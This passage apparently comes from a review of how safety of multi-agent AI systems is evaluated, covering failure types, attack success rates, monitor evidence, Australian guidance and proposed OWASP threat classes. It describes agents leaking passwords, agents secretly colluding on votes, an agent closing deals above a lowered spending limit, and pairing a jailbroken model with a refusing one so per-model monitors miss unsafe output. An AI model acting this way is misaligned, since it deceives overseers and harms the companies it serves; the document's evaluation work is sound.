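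All 44 evaluations report or vary who takes part, which includes the agents' models, their roles and how independent they are. The audit doesn't show how many evaluations varied the mix, because it counts a paper that only states that every agent ran on one model the same as a paper that compares five mixes.

In 42 of the 44, the same agents take part from start to finish. The other two let agents start a limited number of sub-agents, all under one administrator. So almost nobody has evaluated a population that strangers can join or leave.

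### Whether a failure needs a group

Yang and colleagues distinguish four roles that interaction can play in a failure.

| Role of interaction | What happens if the agents are separated | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The failure stays about the same | A planted web page fools the payment agent, and would also have fooled it working alone |
| Amplified | The failure can still happen, but is less likely or does less harm | Agents on GPT-5.4 leaked a password in 69 per cent of runs as a group and 11 per cent alone |
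| Created by combination | The failure disappears | One agent can edit supplier records and another can release payments |
| Inherently collective | The question stops making sense | Agents that should vote independently on a new account secretly coordinate |

A researcher can tell an inherited failure from an amplified one by trying the same attack on a single agent. The audit found 21 evaluations of these two kinds of failure, and only six included this comparison. The other 15 showed that an attack works on a group, but it might have worked just as well on one agent.

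Some failures, such as collusion, cannot occur with a single agent, so researchers studying them have to keep the group and change the relationship in question, for example by cutting a communication link. Of the 36 evaluations that studied such failures, 12 made a change of this kind.

Even if every study made these comparisons, they would not show whether the mix of agents matters. Testing agents separately shows whether a failure requires a group, but not whether the agents in that group must differ. Testing that requires keeping the group and replacing its members with copies of one model, or the reverse, as Nilayam and colleagues did with their panels. Yang and colleagues warn that such changes often alter several factors at once, because a new arrangement can change who talks to whom, what they share and who holds authority. They want researchers to change one factor at a time where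 possible, and to record the model, execution settings, state of the environment and version of the evaluator for each run. These records would preserve much of what an investigator needs to know about each agent's condition.

### Four success rates from one experiment

Thirteen of the 44 works calculate an attack success rate, but they count different things. Suppose the purchasing company runs 100 tests on its six agents, with ten malicious messages in each test. Agents obey 30 of the 1,000 messages, and no agent obeys more than one per test. At least one agent obeys in 20 tests, and money reaches the attacker in two. The success rate is 3% if the company counts messages, 5% if it counts each agent in each test, 20% if it counts tests in which any agent obeyed, and 2% if it counts tests in which the attacker received money.

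The attack success rate could then correctly be reported as 3 per cent of messages, 5 per cent of agents, 20 per cent of tests if obeying counts as success, or 2 per cent of tests if only a payment counts. Averaging one study's 20 per cent with another's 2 per cent would be meaningless even if both studies had tested the same system.

Yang and colleagues ask researchers to name the unit and the event they count, and to measure how far an attack gets as well as whether it succeeds. A single rate for the whole system does not distinguish an attack that the first agent stopped from one that spread through five agents before the sixth stopped it. If the company upgrades its agents and the new sixth agent is weaker against attacks, the second attack may start to succeed while the first still fails.

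Twenty of the works examined full records of their runs, but only one reported an explicit graph of which events depended on which. Even such a graph doesn't prove what caused a failure, so Yang and colleagues recommend replaying the run with a step changed or removed.

### How certain the evidence on verification is

Dantas and colleagues graded nine main claims from research on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of agents' plans. They used GRADE, a scale from clinical medicine whose grades are high, moderate, low and very low. The grade indicates how close a reported figure probably is to what more and larger studies would find. A figure graded very low is likely to be well off, although the claim behind it may still be broadly right.

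Each claim started with a rating of high and lost one level for each of these weaknesses it had: flaws in the study, such as unreleased code; conflicting results; a test setting unlike real use; and too little data. Seven of the nine claims fell three levels to very low.

One of those seven findings is that, when a monitor blocked unsafe actions, agents in most settings completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks safely and correctly. The finding comes from one study of one kind of customer-service task, with no confidence interval. Two other benchmarks showed a similar gap using different measures, so the problem is probably real, but a company should not base its plans on the 5 per cent figure. The figures for how often language models correctly translate requirements into a formal planning language also received the lowest grade.

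Two claims are graded moderate, and neither concerns groups of agents. The first is that none of 16 agents scored above 60 per cent on a broad safety benchmark. The second is that models write grammatically valid temporal logic more than 90 per cent of the time.

Even these grades are too high. GRADE's rules start observational studies at low, but Dantas and colleagues started at high because benchmarks with fixed tasks and automatic scoring are better controlled. They suggest that stricter readers lower every grade by one level. But low is two levels below high, so the right adjustment is two levels, which would put all nine claims at very low. The grades also reflect one reviewer's judgement, on a scale designed for medical evidence.

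Dantas and colleagues also compared which dangers seven verification and enforcement systems address. Only one of the seven, Meta's LlamaFirewall, had faced adversarial tests, and it does not address groups of agents. (MAS-Guard, which Kachuee and colleagues tested on groups under attack, is not among the seven.)

### What Australia's guidance asks for

In August 2026, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published advice it had commissioned from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. The advice does not commit the government to any course of action. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share.

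| Who governs the agents | How to test | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs them all | Assemble the whole system in a sandbox, as it will run in use, and inject faults | The number of states grows combinatorially, and runs vary |
| Several organisations share a set of rules | Oblige every member to join tests in a shared environment | No member can inspect the others' agents |
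| Nobody governs them all | Attack your own agents as a capable stranger would, and keep updating the tests | Strangers can hide what their agents can do, and the environment keeps changing |

The purchasing service seems to belong in the first row, but Reid and colleagues warn that a system no longer belongs there as soon as a supplier or customer also uses an agent, which the company may not notice.

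For the first row, they ask for evidence only about the combination of agents that the company will run. The faults to inject include missing sub-agents, corrupted outputs and tools that return contradictory results. Testing one combination well is practical, and it avoids most of the problem of having too many combinations to test, until somebody upgrades an agent.

If there is no shared test environment, the company can build plausible outside agents itself. Reid and colleagues suggest using copies of its own agent as one option. They concede that this is less valid than joint testing. The experiments on collaboration suggest it may be much less valid, since results with copies explained less than half of the variation among mixed teams.

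Much of the remaining advice concerns process. Every agent should have its own identity, linked to a named person who answers for it, and should prove its authority for each privileged action. For example, a company might authorise a procurement agent to spend $20,000, then lower the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. If the agent checked its authority only at the start, it could close a deal above the new limit. A short test with freshly started agents would probably miss this, because the failure depends on what the agent has carried over from earlier.

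The human reviewers need testing too. Reid and colleagues recommend inserting known errors into the requests sent to them for approval and counting how many they catch. For the finance department that guards the register of approved accounts, this would directly test an assumption that the payment property depends on.

Reid and colleagues recommend mapping which data crosses organisational boundaries, citing Singapore's January 2026 framework for agentic AI. They also recommend injecting faults, citing NIST's risk-management playbook.

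Some of the advice is ahead of current practice. Reid and colleagues spoke with industry and found few organisations that had deliberately connected agents, and none that had linked different agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. Many agents never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors expect a full list of what a system might do, and nobody can write one. Reid and colleagues raise the possibility of assessing an agent more like an apprentice, by gathering evidence as it works, although an agent, unlike an apprentice, cannot be held to account.

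### Proposed additions to OWASP's threat guide

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has a guide to identifying threats to multi-agent systems. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) proposed 17 further classes of threat in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*. They judged that the guide omitted ten of these and covered the other seven only in part.

One of the ten is an attack that combines agents with different abilities, each of which follows the rules when alone. In the example given, a leading model that refuses harmful requests writes code while a jailbroken model supplies unsafe phrasing, and monitoring either model alone does not reveal the danger in their combined output. Another is a checking agent that inherits permission to act. In the purchasing service, this might be an audit agent that acquires the bank credential.

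A threat list prompts a company to think about combinations, but it does not show that any particular combination is safe. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt also suggest robustness tests, such as delaying or corrupting messages and planting malicious agents in networks of different shapes. These tests vary the faults and the connections, but testing their own example would also require varying which models work together.

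Two researchers proposed the additions, which are not OWASP policy, and some of the gaps may have narrowed since. OWASP now lists ten leading risks for agentic applications. Reid and colleagues cite this list when they advise rechecking an agent's authority at every privileged action.

### How much testing is enough

None of these authors says how many combinations, partners or runs would be enough. An earlier Gradient Institute report, published in 2025 and covering agents under one organisation's control, comes closest. In it, Reid and colleagues recommend four stages: simple simulations, a realistic sandbox, a small pilot with extra human oversight, and full use with monitoring. If the results of one stage disagree with those of the previous stage, the organisation should find out why before going on. The pilot can mislead, because the extra oversight may hide coordination failures that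 appear once that oversight is reduced.

At each stage, the company should ask five questions about validity. Do the tests cover the cases that matter? Do their results predict what happens in use? Do they measure what they are meant to measure? Would the results hold in other settings? What happens if people rely on results that are wrong? A covering array helps with the first question, but it doesn't show that a simulated seller behaves like a real one.

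Reid and colleagues also argue that a company that rewords an agent's instructions or gives it a new tool is in effect testing a different agent. They suggest rewording instructions without changing their meaning, to see whether the group's behaviour shifts. If an AI model judges the results, the company should check it against human judges again whenever the agents' underlying models change, because an upgrade can cast doubt on the AI judge as well as on earlier results.

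Reid and colleagues propose multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor to allow for the gap between simulation and real use. They do not specify its size, but advise using a larger factor for complex simulations than for simple, well-validated ones. If a simulation produces no failures, the company should multiply the upper limit on the failure rate instead, because zero times any factor is still zero. After 29,956 runs without a failure, that limit is 1 in 10,000. A safety factor of 10 raises it to 1 in 1,000, or up to ten false payments a year for a company that makes 10,000 purchases a year. A factor of 100 raises it to 1 in 100, or up to 100 false payments a year.
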